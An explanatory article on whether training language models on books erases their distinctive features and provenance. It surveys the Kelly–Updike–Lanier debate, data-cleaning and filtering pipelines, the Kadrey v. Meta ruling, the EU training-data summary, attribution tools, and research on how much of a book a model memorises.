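# Does training AI on books erase them? The loss of distinctive features and provenance in large text corpora

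## What does it mean to say that training on books erases them?

Large language models are computer programs that write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. Companies build them by running a statistical procedure over very large collections of writing, including books. Some critics say that this process erases the books, meaning that each book loses what set it apart from others and its tie to its author. A few of them compare the result to burning or pulping. Defenders reply that a language model is another way for people to draw on what others have written, as print, the library and the search engine were before it.

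The main positions in this debate were in print by 2010, when the issue was Google's scanning of whole libraries. Much of what people now say about language models adapts those positions.

### From a book to a model

The body of text on which a model trains is its *corpus*. Software first cuts the corpus into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words: "house" is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take three or four. During training the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The procedure then checks which token the author in fact wrote, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have scored a little higher. Over the whole corpus, training looks for the internal numbers that make the sum

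log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

as large as possible. Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token in view of the ones before it.

This stage produces a *base model*, which can only continue a text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate example answers, then reward answers that people prefer or that pass a check for correctness. Tens of thousands of people rate outputs, according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025).

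The word "book" can refer to a work, a text or a copy. *Middlemarch* is a *work* created by George Eliot. Its *text* is the sequence of words, which differs slightly between the first printing and a corrected edition. A *copy* is a single instance of the text, such as a paperback on a shelf or a file on a server. A fire destroys the text only if it burns every remaining copy, and even then some of the work may survive in quotations and in people's memories.

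### Three losses under one word

"Erasure" can refer to the destruction of the paper copy, since some companies buy printed books, cut them up to scan them and throw the pages away. It can refer to the loss of *provenance*, the record of who wrote a passage, which work and edition it came from, and how it reached its current holder. Or it can refer to the loss of a book's *distinctive features*, meaning its style, structure, ideas and vocabulary. Model outputs would show this last kind of loss if they were more alike on a given subject than the human texts the models were trained on.

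Each of these losses can happen without the others. Someone who scanned a library and then burned it down would destroy every paper copy but keep the authors' names and all their sentences. An anonymous ballad has lost its provenance but keeps its distinctive features. A chatbot that credits a novelist by name but retells her plot in generic prose keeps the provenance and loses nearly everything else. Evidence for one loss is therefore not evidence for another, and the remedies differ too, since preserving paper copies does not help an author whom nobody credits.

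### The argument in premises

Put carefully, the charge runs like this:

1. Part of a book's value lies in what is peculiar to it, and in readers' knowing it as its author's.
2. Training keeps what helps to predict text in general.
3. So the model loses the book's peculiar features and its source.
4. Readers increasingly meet books through models.
5. So culture loses what the destruction of the books would take from it.

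Premise 1 is a value judgement that no experiment will settle, but evidence can show whether authors and readers behave as if it were true. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) sorts writers' motives into financial, social and intrinsic ones. A blanket licence can pay writers without anyone tracing their sentences, but writers gain a reputation as experts only if readers can see whose knowledge they are reading. Cohen, an author in line for a payment from the copyright settlement between authors and the AI company Anthropic, asks whether money alone can fully compensate authors.

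Premise 2 is partly a mathematical claim, and the critics' usual picture needs correcting, because nothing in the training objective favours discarding rare phrases. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, points out in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that the sum above is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that the best score goes to the model that reproduces the actual distribution of text in the corpus. If one writer in a hundred calls the sea "wine-dark" and the other ninety-nine call it "blue", the average score is highest when the model gives "wine-dark" a probability of exactly one in a hundred. A model that gave the phrase almost no probability would be penalized heavily each time it appeared, since the logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number.

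Training tends to lose a book's distinctive features because most passages a model has to continue never appeared in its training data, so it must treat different-looking contexts as if they were similar. Statisticians call this smoothing, and Shalizi notes that it implicitly settles which distinctions make no difference. He and the political scientist Henry Farrell add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that fitting a model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations in exchange for better performance in common ones. Features peculiar to one book are rare almost by definition, so Premise 2 holds as a tendency. Researchers can measure how far it holds for a given book, for instance by prompting a model to see which passages it can reproduce.

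Step 3 has two parts that need separate tests, though it seems to follow simply from premise 2. To test whether distinctive features are lost, researchers can compare a model's outputs with human texts written for the same task, or ask the model to write like a particular author. Testing whether the source is lost requires attribution, which means connecting an output to the training texts that shaped it. Wührl and colleagues call this problem "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial services do not disclose their training data and partly because there is no agreement on what deserves credit. "Grass is green" needs no reference and a reporter's scoop does, but a borrowed style falls somewhere in between, and a search for matching words will not find it.

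A book's distinctive features can survive in a model even if they seldom appear in what it writes, because prompts and post-training both affect which of its possible continuations a reader sees. Information about sources can survive too. Farrell and Shalizi, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, say that someone with the right access to both model and corpus can trace an output back to individual source texts and their authors. If they are right, a reader whose answer names no author has lost the provenance, but someone else may still be able to recover it.

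Testing premise 4 requires figures on what people read. Wührl and colleagues describe chatbots as a new channel between writers and readers, and cite reports that fewer people visit the original sources than when they used web search. Those reports are evidence about websites, and data on book sales and library loans would test the premise more directly.

Erasure in this sense means harmfully playing down works that deserve a place. The last step in showing that it has happened is to compare what readers have with what they would otherwise have had. Training a model on one copy of a book leaves other copies intact. Culture would lose as much as if the book were destroyed only if the model replaced it. If readers use both, culture loses much less.

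### The universal library and the single book

The idea that all books might merge into one began as a hope. In *Scan This Book!* (New York Times Magazine, 2006), Kevin Kelly, a writer long associated with *Wired*, welcomed Google's plan to scan the holdings of five research libraries. He expected readers and software to link, tag, quote and rearrange the scanned pages until the whole library became one text, "the world's only book". He also estimated that about 75 per cent of the books in the world's libraries were orphans, abandoned by their publishers and with unclear legal status, and he thought they would in effect disappear unless they were scanned.

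The single book in Kelly's essay is made of links, so a reader who clicks on a footnote lands in the book it cites. This makes sources easier to trace, which is nearly the opposite of what critics say about language models. Kelly also gave a reason to doubt that mixing is a loss at all. Before cheap printing, he wrote, people found it easier to make their own version of a work than to copy it exactly, and fairy tales gained depth as many tellers altered them. Such a tradition has no named authors and does not obviously suffer for it. But those tellers added variety by changing the tales, and whether a model also adds variety or instead removes it is an empirical question.

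John Updike answered Kelly in a speech to booksellers that the *New York Times* printed as "The End of Authorship". He said that books literally have edges, and he feared that the book revolution, which had taught people to cherish their individuality, would end in a "sparkling cloud of snippets" (quoted in the Institute for the Future of the Book's *the least interesting conversation in the world continues*). He also complained that writing would lose "accountability and intimacy" if it stopped being communication from one person to another.

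The essayist Sven Birkerts took up that phrase in AGNI's *The Hive Life* and supplied the theory behind it, which is also the best defence of premise 1. He argued that information depends on context. A telephone directory, for example, is useless until somebody needs a number. In his view, a book is a context that one person has built and fought for, and only in a narrow sense a store of contents. Taking out its parts and linking them to parts of other books destroys the tension that held them together. If Birkerts is right, a book could lose something even if a database contained every one of its sentences.

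The Institute for the Future of the Book quotes one of Updike's critics, Christine Boese, who found it peculiar that he appealed to the Renaissance, a time of upheaval when defenders of the old order might have preferred the monks' manuscripts to print. The institute itself thought that search is a tool for reaching books and that both men had exaggerated its importance. That is a fair reply about search, which leads readers to the page, but a weaker one about a system that generates its own answers.

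Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued that the outcome depends on this difference. His *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) contains the best-known sentence in the debate, which people often quote without its condition. In the passage reproduced on the reading site A Working Library, Lanier describes companies scanning library books into the cloud. If readers reach those books through interfaces that encourage mash-ups of fragments and hide the context and authorship of each, he writes, "there will only be one book". He likened the result to North Korea, a society with a single book. The review reposted in Edge's *A Rebel in Cyberspace, Fighting Collectivism* (2010) sets this warning beside Kelly's prediction, and both describe the same library. Lanier objected to one way of giving readers access to the text, but not to scanning itself.

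A chatbot that answers from its training and names nobody meets Lanier's condition about as fully as any system could. Other designs meet it less fully. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023) write that this supplies provenance by connecting the answer to the documents behind it. But it does so only for the documents the software fetched. The corpus from which the model got its fluency stays uncredited, and Wührl and colleagues observe that a reader who has a satisfactory answer may never follow the link. Lanier has since argued for a more thorough remedy. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he proposes that people think of AI as a collaboration among everyone whose data went into it, and his 2023 talk, *Data Dignity and the Inversion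 of AI*, ties this to calculating how much each input influenced a result.

### The blurry JPEG

Kelly, Updike and Lanier wrote about libraries in which the scanned sentences stay intact. Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, applied the argument to the model itself in a *New Yorker* essay of February 2023, comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. The JPEG image format saves space by discarding detail, and software fills the gaps with a plausible approximation when it displays the picture. Pixel Envy's *Large Language Models Are Blurry JPEGs of the Web* quotes the passage in which Chiang says that a user who wants an exact sequence will not find it. He adds that the picture as a whole looks no less sharp, because the approximation arrives as grammatical prose. Fluent paragraphs therefore don't show readers that something is missing, as a smudged photograph would.

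The comparison illustrates steps 2 and 3 but doesn't prove them. "Never exact" is a factual claim, and tests of individual passages can contradict it. The blur is also uneven. Models do best on what is common in their training data and worst on what is rare, so a much-quoted classic should be blurred less than a forgotten memoir.

Farrell's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, in Programmable Mutter, summarises Chiang's 2024 argument about the loss of distinctive features. Chiang argues that a story of ten thousand words records something like ten thousand choices, and that a model fills in the choices a short prompt leaves open with an average of what other writers chose, which is bound to be dull. A commenter in Tildes' *Why AI isn't going to make art* objected that text has no averages. Nothing lies halfway between the letters "a" and "b", so a model has to pick one. The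 commenter added that base models are often bizarre and funny, and that the blandness comes from post-training. The objection shows that "average" is the wrong word, but a model that nearly always picks the most likely option would also be dull.

Farrell gives an example of how that happens and why people might want it. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the games of moderately skilled chess players, and it could play better than any of them. They got this result at a low *temperature*, which makes a model's choices more predictable. Each player makes idiosyncratic mistakes, and the model avoids them by settling on the move most of the players would recognise as good. Some of a novel's idiosyncrasies are its style, and the same operation that improves the chess would remove them.

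Ed Simon's essay *AI Companies Are Pulping Our Humanity* (August 2026, in the arts magazine *Hyperallergic*) calls the buying, scanning and pulping of out-of-print books by AI companies "literal erasure" and "libricide". It opens with Michael Servetus, who was burned for heresy in 1553 and whose *The Restoration of Christianity* survived in three copies. Simon considers the companies more noxious than John Calvin, who was responsible for the execution. Most of the books he mourns are the kind that Kelly wanted to save by scanning.

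Simon's essay moves between different kinds of loss without distinguishing them. His warning that a company could be destroying some of the last copies of a book is about paper. He also complains that the machine would reduce Servetus's theology to fodder for plagiarism, which is about provenance and features and would apply even if scanning left every book undamaged. He calls the case "unique and terrifying" because of its purpose, which is to feed a technology meant to replace people. He concedes that publishers routinely pulp unsold books, nearly a quarter of each year's releases by the figure he cites. The Servetus comparison fits only partly, because those three copies mattered as the only ones that still preserved the text, whereas a scan preserves the text even if its owner lets nobody read it.

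### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell and colleagues agree that training loses detail, and call large models "lossy JPEGs" of their corpora, but they reject the idea that this loss amounts to destruction. Societies, they argue, have long relied on summaries that discard most of the detail. A market price compresses countless facts about production into one number, and government statistics condense facts about a population. Such summaries are selective and nobody can reconstruct the original from them, yet they let people coordinate on a scale that full detail would make impossible. On this view, large models do for written culture what prices do for an economy. They class the models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as a *cultural technology*, a means for people to use what others have found out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application, for example,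 is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

Shalizi likens the models to a library's card catalogue, which also connected readers with other people's work. He acknowledges that the models are best at conveying formulas, templates, tropes and stereotypes, but he thinks better of these than most critics do. The stock format of a scientific paper, for example, helps readers find the reagents quickly. Much of culture consists of forms that belong to nobody in particular, and a technology that passes them on takes nothing from the writers who used them.

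This is a good answer to the claim that compression is destruction, but a weaker one to the complaint about provenance. A catalogue card gives the author, title and shelf so that the reader can find the book, whereas a chatbot's answer may give none of these and leave the reader with no reason to look for it. The paper also does not claim that the complaint about features is mistaken. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will homogenise culture or fragment it, and they see an intrinsic tendency towards homogenisation, because the models are most accurate where the training data are most common. They think people could counter this by designing systems that draw on the variety in the corpus, for example by having models with different perspectives argue with one another.

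Kelly has not changed his mind. In The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, written after the Anthropic settlement, he reports that four of his books were in the pirated library at issue and says that he feels honoured. He predicts that authors will soon pay to have models trained on their work, because a book that models have not been trained on will be "essentially unknown". He offers no usage figures to support this forecast, so it does little to establish premise 4. But unlike Simon's essay, it treats being left out of the corpus as the danger to a book.

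## What happens to a book when it becomes training data?

The novel *The Saltmarsh Road* (1894) and its author, Edith Marrow, are invented for this example. The book's title runs along the top of page 143. A fisherman speaks two lines in dialect, and a footnote explains one of his words. Another word is in italics. A row of asterisks separates two scenes, and the last sentence continues on page 144.

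Two open projects give real figures for what would happen to such a page. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of nearly a million scanned books from Harvard Library. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data. The main sources of that data are web pages, scientific PDFs and computer code, with no collection of novels among them, so Marrow's page would reach the models only if somebody had posted the text online. Commercial developers publish much less about their methods, which may differ.

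### From paper to characters

Scanning produces an image of each page, and optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image into a string of characters. Google began doing this for Harvard in 2006, and for each volume it keeps the page images, the recognised text and the library's catalogue data. The string preserves the words in order, with their spelling and punctuation, but not the typeface, the layout or, in most formats, the italics. The images preserve these features, but a text model trains on the string. Cargnelutti and colleagues released the strings first and held back the images, which they offered to share with researchers and libraries.

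OCR also makes mistakes, such as "tbe" for "the", and some developers deal with them by dropping whole documents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, scored each document by how common its individual words are in a large reference corpus and removed those with very low scores. This filter removes badly scanned books, but in principle it could also remove a well-scanned book full of dialect spellings or made-up words, because a score based on single words cannot distinguish misprints from unusual words the author intended.

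### Cleaning and removing duplicates

The next step is to remove everything that is not running text. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) prepared 150 books by keeping only the narrative and deleting front and back matter, illustration captions and decorative separators such as rows of asterisks. The same rules would delete Marrow's title page, and with it her name, the publisher, the date and the edition. Running heads, page numbers and footnotes are usually removed too, because they interrupt the sentences around them. But the asterisks on page 143 mark the end of a scene, and without them it runs into the next.

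Software then removes duplicates. Old novels circulate online in many copies, and repeated text wastes computing time and makes word-for-word memorisation more likely. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of their web documents. They then grouped nearly identical documents and kept the most recently collected one in each group. Finally, they cut repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more (some 80 or 90 English words), keeping at least one occurrence. The three steps reduced the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion.

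Suppose one website carries the 1894 text of *The Saltmarsh Road* and another carries a revised text of 1902. Deduplication software may treat them as near-copies and keep whichever the crawler fetched last, rather than choosing on editorial grounds. Removing repeated passages can also delete a passage from its own book. If reviewers often quote the paragraph about the tide on page 143, the copy that survives may be in a review.

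### What quality filters discard

Before removing duplicates, Ettinger and colleagues used simple rules to cut their web collection of 252.6 billion documents by 84.6 per cent. The rules removed spam, adult sites, pages not in English, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and very short or very long pages. Most of this is no loss to literature, though a whole novel posted as one web page could exceed the length limit.

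A classifier then scores the remaining text. Developers train it on examples of good text and ordinary text, so its scores depend on the examples they choose. Some earlier filters used books as good examples. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes one, built for Google's PaLM model, whose good examples came from Wikipedia, a set of web pages and a books corpus. The good examples for Olmo 3 were sets of instructions with model answers, plain-language explanations from an internet forum, and conversations with chatbots. A page of Victorian fiction therefore scores well to the extent that it resembles a helpful answer. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate how such scores can be used with a sampling scheme that removes the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of documents on a topic and includes each of the top 5 per cent seven times.

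Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how such filters affect different kinds of writing. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by topic and format, then selected the roughly 30 billion tokens that each of two widely used filters scored highest. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext rates how closely a page resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. They also calculated the mixture of topics and formats that would give the best results on two multiple-choice tests, one of knowledge and one of common sense. The table shows the share of each corpus, in per cent.

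| Kind of web page | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Mixture tuned to the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Tutorial (format) | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 20.3 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 1.3 |

FineWeb-Edu cut creative writing's share of the tokens by about a third, while DCLM-fasttext nearly tripled it. Each filter kept about 15 per cent of all tokens, so roughly a tenth of the creative writing survived FineWeb-Edu and more than two-fifths survived DCLM-fasttext. Whether quality filtering reduces literature's share therefore depends on the filter. The tuned mixture would do the most damage to creative writing, because training on stories does not raise a model's score on either test. These figures describe web pages, and whole books might fare differently.

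Models learn only from the text a filter keeps, so filtering also changed how well they predicted ordinary web text. Wettig and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Training on a random sample of the cleaned text gave a perplexity of 12.1, while training on the text that FineWeb-Edu selected gave 14.7, although the FineWeb-Edu model did better on the tests.

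Style affects the score even when the content stays the same. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. Three classifiers gave the rewrites higher scores on average, and between 5 and 7 per cent of documents moved from rejection to acceptance at the usual threshold. In a further test with FineWeb-Edu, the rewrites scored higher in all 26 subject areas. In books and literature, about three-quarters of them scored close to or above the originals' median score. The model may have altered some content, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the experiment is close to a direct test of whether filters penalise a distinctive style, and the results show that they favour an encyclopaedic one.

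Classifiers may also remove good writing in dialect, colloquial speech and the language of particular social groups, according to an earlier finding reported in *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025). Because the classifier scores whole documents, two lines of a fisherman's dialect would be unlikely to get *The Saltmarsh Road* removed. A novel narrated entirely in dialect would be at more risk.

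Developers with enough computing power may eventually have less reason to filter out odd prose. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a pool of web text with five filtered versions of it. Once a model was large enough and had trained for long enough, it did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version. The pool held only about 670 million tokens, though, and Olmo 3's main training mix has nearly nine thousand times as many, so the result may not hold at that scale.

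### Tokens, windows and the order of words

A book's words stay in order when it becomes training data, although some descriptions suggest that software breaks books into loose words and mixes them together. The text is split into tokens, which can be joined again to give back the same string, commas included. The tokens of page 143 then go into training in the order Marrow wrote them.

The software does cut the book into *windows*, the fixed-length stretches of text that a model trains on. Ettinger and colleagues joined their documents end to end and cut the result every 8,192 tokens. With the tokenizer of GPT-4, from which Olmo 3's derives, the Harvard scans average about 700 tokens a page and 256,000 a volume, so a window holds nearly twelve pages and an average volume fills about 31 windows. The cuts can fall anywhere in a chapter. A window may start at page 143, and the model then has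 to predict that page's first sentence without the pages before it. If the novel ends partway through a window, an unrelated document fills the rest.

The window's length limits which of a book's distinctive features a model can pick up. Marrow's vocabulary and sentence rhythm show within a page. A running joke may need ten pages. But if she plants a clue in chapter two and explains it in chapter twenty, no 8,192-token window contains both. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* used even shorter passages of 500 to 800 tokens, or about one page each.

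A final stage of training extended Olmo 3's context window to 65,536 tokens, or about 94 average pages. Ettinger and colleagues packed documents in a way that split fewer of them, and kept the model from using text in one document to predict text in another. This stage accounted for less than 2 per cent of all training tokens, and its long documents were scientific PDFs. The team also ran those PDFs through a standard compression program and left out the fifth that shrank most and the fifth that shrank least, which removed very repetitive and very dense text.

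Training software shuffles the windows, so those from one novel end up far apart among pages of code, chemistry and shopping advice. In the main training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model, the software processed a batch of 512 windows, or about 4.2 million tokens, at each step, then adjusted the model's internal numbers once. Page 143 would make up about one part in 6,000 of such a batch, and about one part in 8.5 billion of the main training run. Parts of the page may still be recognisable afterwards if the model has memorised them.

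Some text does lose its wording before training. For a middle stage of training, Ettinger and colleagues used a language model to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 per cent of that stage's tokens. They also had a model write new pieces around snippets from scientific PDFs, in forms that included flashcards, a game show and a dinner party. The facts may survive this rewriting while the original writer's sentences do not, so the critics' description fits this practice much better than it fits ordinary training.

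### How the author's name drops out

Provenance is easier to lose than word order because it sits in the parts of a book that cleaning removes. Much the same happens to news articles. For *Reading the News* (2026), researchers adapted language models to Swedish news by training them to continue articles. They first removed bylines, along with links and advertisements, as text "peripheral to the main article content".

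Even a pipeline that keeps the title page separates most of the book from it. The title page shares a window with the first dozen pages or so. If an average volume fills 31 windows, the other 30 lack the author's name unless it recurs in the text. Running heads would have put the title in every window, but cleaning usually removes them. A model can still learn from reviews and encyclopaedias that Marrow wrote *The Saltmarsh Road*, but it has much less evidence connecting her name to the particular sentences on page 143.

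One lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, tested whether removing such information breaks the law. A group of authors sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. They based part of their case on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title and its author's name, according to Vanderbilt Law School. The Act forbids anyone to intentionally remove this information if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement.

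The authors alleged that Meta had stripped the information from their books to hide its sources. They said the company knew that Llama was especially prone to memorising such notices and reproducing them in its output unless they were removed from the training data. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let this claim proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that removal had made infringement easier, reasoning that cleaner training data does not make copying any simpler. But taking the authors' allegations as true, as he had to at that stage, he found that they supported a "reasonable, if not particularly strong, inference" of concealment.

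The claim failed in June because Judge Chhabria had ruled, on the evidence before him, that Meta's copying of the books for training was fair use, which US law does not treat as infringement. The court's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) concludes that there was therefore no infringement for the removal to conceal. Chhabria added that Congress could hardly have meant to excuse people who make fair use of a work and then hold them liable for having "removed some boilerplate in doing so". He also noted that violating the same section can carry criminal penalties, and thought it inconceivable that these would apply to an act that aided something lawful. A court in New Jersey had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, but he found its reasons unpersuasive.

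The court did not deny that Meta removed the information, and it did not decide whether authors lose something when a company does so. It made the claim depend on fair use, so authors who defeated a fair-use defence on better evidence could raise it again. The allegation is hard to reconcile with the view that training inevitably separates a book from its author. If Llama did tend to reproduce copyright notices, training had kept some link between text and source, and people removed that link when they prepared the data.

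### Keeping the record

The simplest way to preserve a book's provenance is to keep its catalogue entry with the text. Harvard's corpus does this for 983,004 public-domain volumes, about 242 billion tokens. Each volume has its library barcode and bibliographic record. Cargnelutti and colleagues marked the fields their own software generated to distinguish them from the librarians' work. They supply the original OCR text and, where suitable, a corrected version. A researcher who finds a sentence in the corpus can trace it to a specific physical volume at Harvard, which hardly any web corpus allows.

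Old catalogue records have gaps, however. The team could not assign a valid publication date to about a third of the original collection, partly because librarians had recorded some dates as uncertain and partly because periodicals span a range of dates. The corpus also leaves out books still in copyright, whose authors have the most at stake. And because the record is stored in a separate field from the text, a developer can train on the text alone, in which case the model will learn nothing about Marrow from the record.

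Attaching the source to the text during training would address that. The developer puts a label, such as a web address or an author and title, at the start of each document, and the model learns to predict the text given the label. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tianyu Gao and others, which found that models performed better when their training data included this kind of information. This gives developers their own reason to keep labels. But a label at the start of a novel appears only in the first window unless the software repeats it in every one.

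Khalifa and others (2024) trained models to cite documents from their own training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) include this among the methods that have not been scaled to corpora of trillions of tokens because they need too much computation. The citations can also be wrong, because the model predicts them as it does any other text.

### Matching outputs to the corpus

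OLMoTrace, a tool by Liu and colleagues, instead leaves the model unchanged and searches the training corpus after the model has answered. It covers the 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the earlier OLMo 2 models. The team sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. For each answer, the tool finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer. Tracing an answer of average length takes about four and a half seconds.

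In one of the team's examples, a story in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a citation for the output or as showing a causal effect on it, so this match doesn't show that the model took the phrase from the fan fiction.

The reason becomes clear if one writes down what a causal claim would mean. Let D be the corpus, d one document in it, x the prompt and y the output. The effect of d on y is the difference

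log p(y | x, trained on D) − log p(y | x, trained on D without d)

A match shows only that the output y and the document d share some words. If a thousand other documents contain the same phrase, removing d would make almost no difference, however exact the match. The model could also have assembled the phrase from parts that appeared separately in its training data. A book may also have a large effect without any match, for instance by teaching the model a type of character or a way of ending chapters. Fan fiction adds a further difficulty because its writers borrow from other authors, so a search may identify the borrower instead of the original author.

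Measuring the difference directly would require retraining the model without d. Influence functions, a statistical method, approximate the difference by using the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each training example mattered. Liu and colleagues describe the method as effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens.

Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves only short fragments that many documents share. A retelling of Marrow's novel with the characters renamed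 would presumably cause the tool to fail in the same way. Exact matching also works only for someone who has the whole corpus, which for most commercial models means the company that built them.

### The European Union's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a template for the summary, as a "common minimal baseline" for what the public should be able to learn.

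A provider has to complete the form before placing a model on the EU market. In the general section, the provider identifies itself and the model the summary covers, and states what kinds of data went into the model and how much there was in total. The provider also has to link to earlier versions of the summary.

The AI Act does not require companies to list individual books. Under recital 107 of its preamble, the summary of training data should be broad rather than technically detailed, and it can name the main data collections and describe other sources in prose. A company that trained on a library of a million novels can therefore comply by naming the library. A novelist who reads the summary may learn that the library was used, but she would still need its catalogue to find out whether her book was in it. There is no public list of the paper books that companies have bought and scanned.

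## How much of a single book survives in a trained model?

Most books leave very little that anyone can retrieve from a trained model, though a few famous ones survive almost complete. Each training step slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called *parameters*, and a model has far too few of them to hold its whole corpus word for word. Confirming that a book was in the corpus therefore does not show whether the model kept any of it.

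### Room for half a million novels

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can hold by training small models on random strings. Such strings contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each string had 64 tokens picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, which comes to 11 bits of information per token and 704 per string. The team then calculated

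bits memorised = bits in the data − bits needed to write out the data with the model's help

The number of memorised bits rose with the number of strings, then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Across the models tested, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

At that rate a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. If a novel of 100,000 words compresses to about 60 kilobytes, the model has room for

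31,500,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 525,000 novels

and nothing else, not even the rules of English grammar.

This is a rough figure. The largest model in the random-string tests had 20 million parameters, so the example applies the result to a model 3,500 times larger. The 60-kilobyte figure assumes compression to less than one bit per character, and an ordinary zip file would be several times larger. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8, enough for only 117,000 novels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for factual knowledge. Morris and colleagues regard their measurements as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

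None of this changes the conclusion, because the corpus is so much larger than what the model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as about 110 million novels. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example would have room for fewer than one in 200 of those novels. That is equivalent to storing one bit for every 60 tokens in the corpus.

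A large collection of books could fit in a model by itself, though. Books3, a pirated collection that several developers have used for training, holds nearly 200,000 books. At 60 kilobytes each, they would take up about 12 gigabytes. So a model's size alone does not explain why it loses a particular book, which has to share space with everything else in the corpus.

Morris and colleagues also observed this competition in real text, using deduplicated web passages. Models trained on small sets could complete every passage. Once a set exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting new text. Models trained on the largest sets completed passages from their training data no more often than unseen ones. A model trained on a very large corpus should likewise complete passages from a book that appears there only once about as often as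 passages from a book it has never seen.

### Which books a model can reproduce

Researchers say that a model has *memorised* a passage if its parameters encode that specific passage, and that they have *extracted* it if they get the model to write it out. A model may have memorised a passage even if extraction fails, and it can sometimes produce a short passage by guessing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked a model to supply the next ten tokens of Wikipedia articles. It got 7.5 per cent right for articles in its training data and 1.8 per cent for comparable articles outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The usual standard for extraction is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

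The most detailed study of individual books applies that standard. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They picked half of the books at random and chose the rest to include bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

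p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A passage counted as extracted if p was at least one in a thousand. To reach that threshold, the model has to give the right token an average probability of about 87 per cent over 50 consecutive tokens. A book's *coverage* is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted passage.

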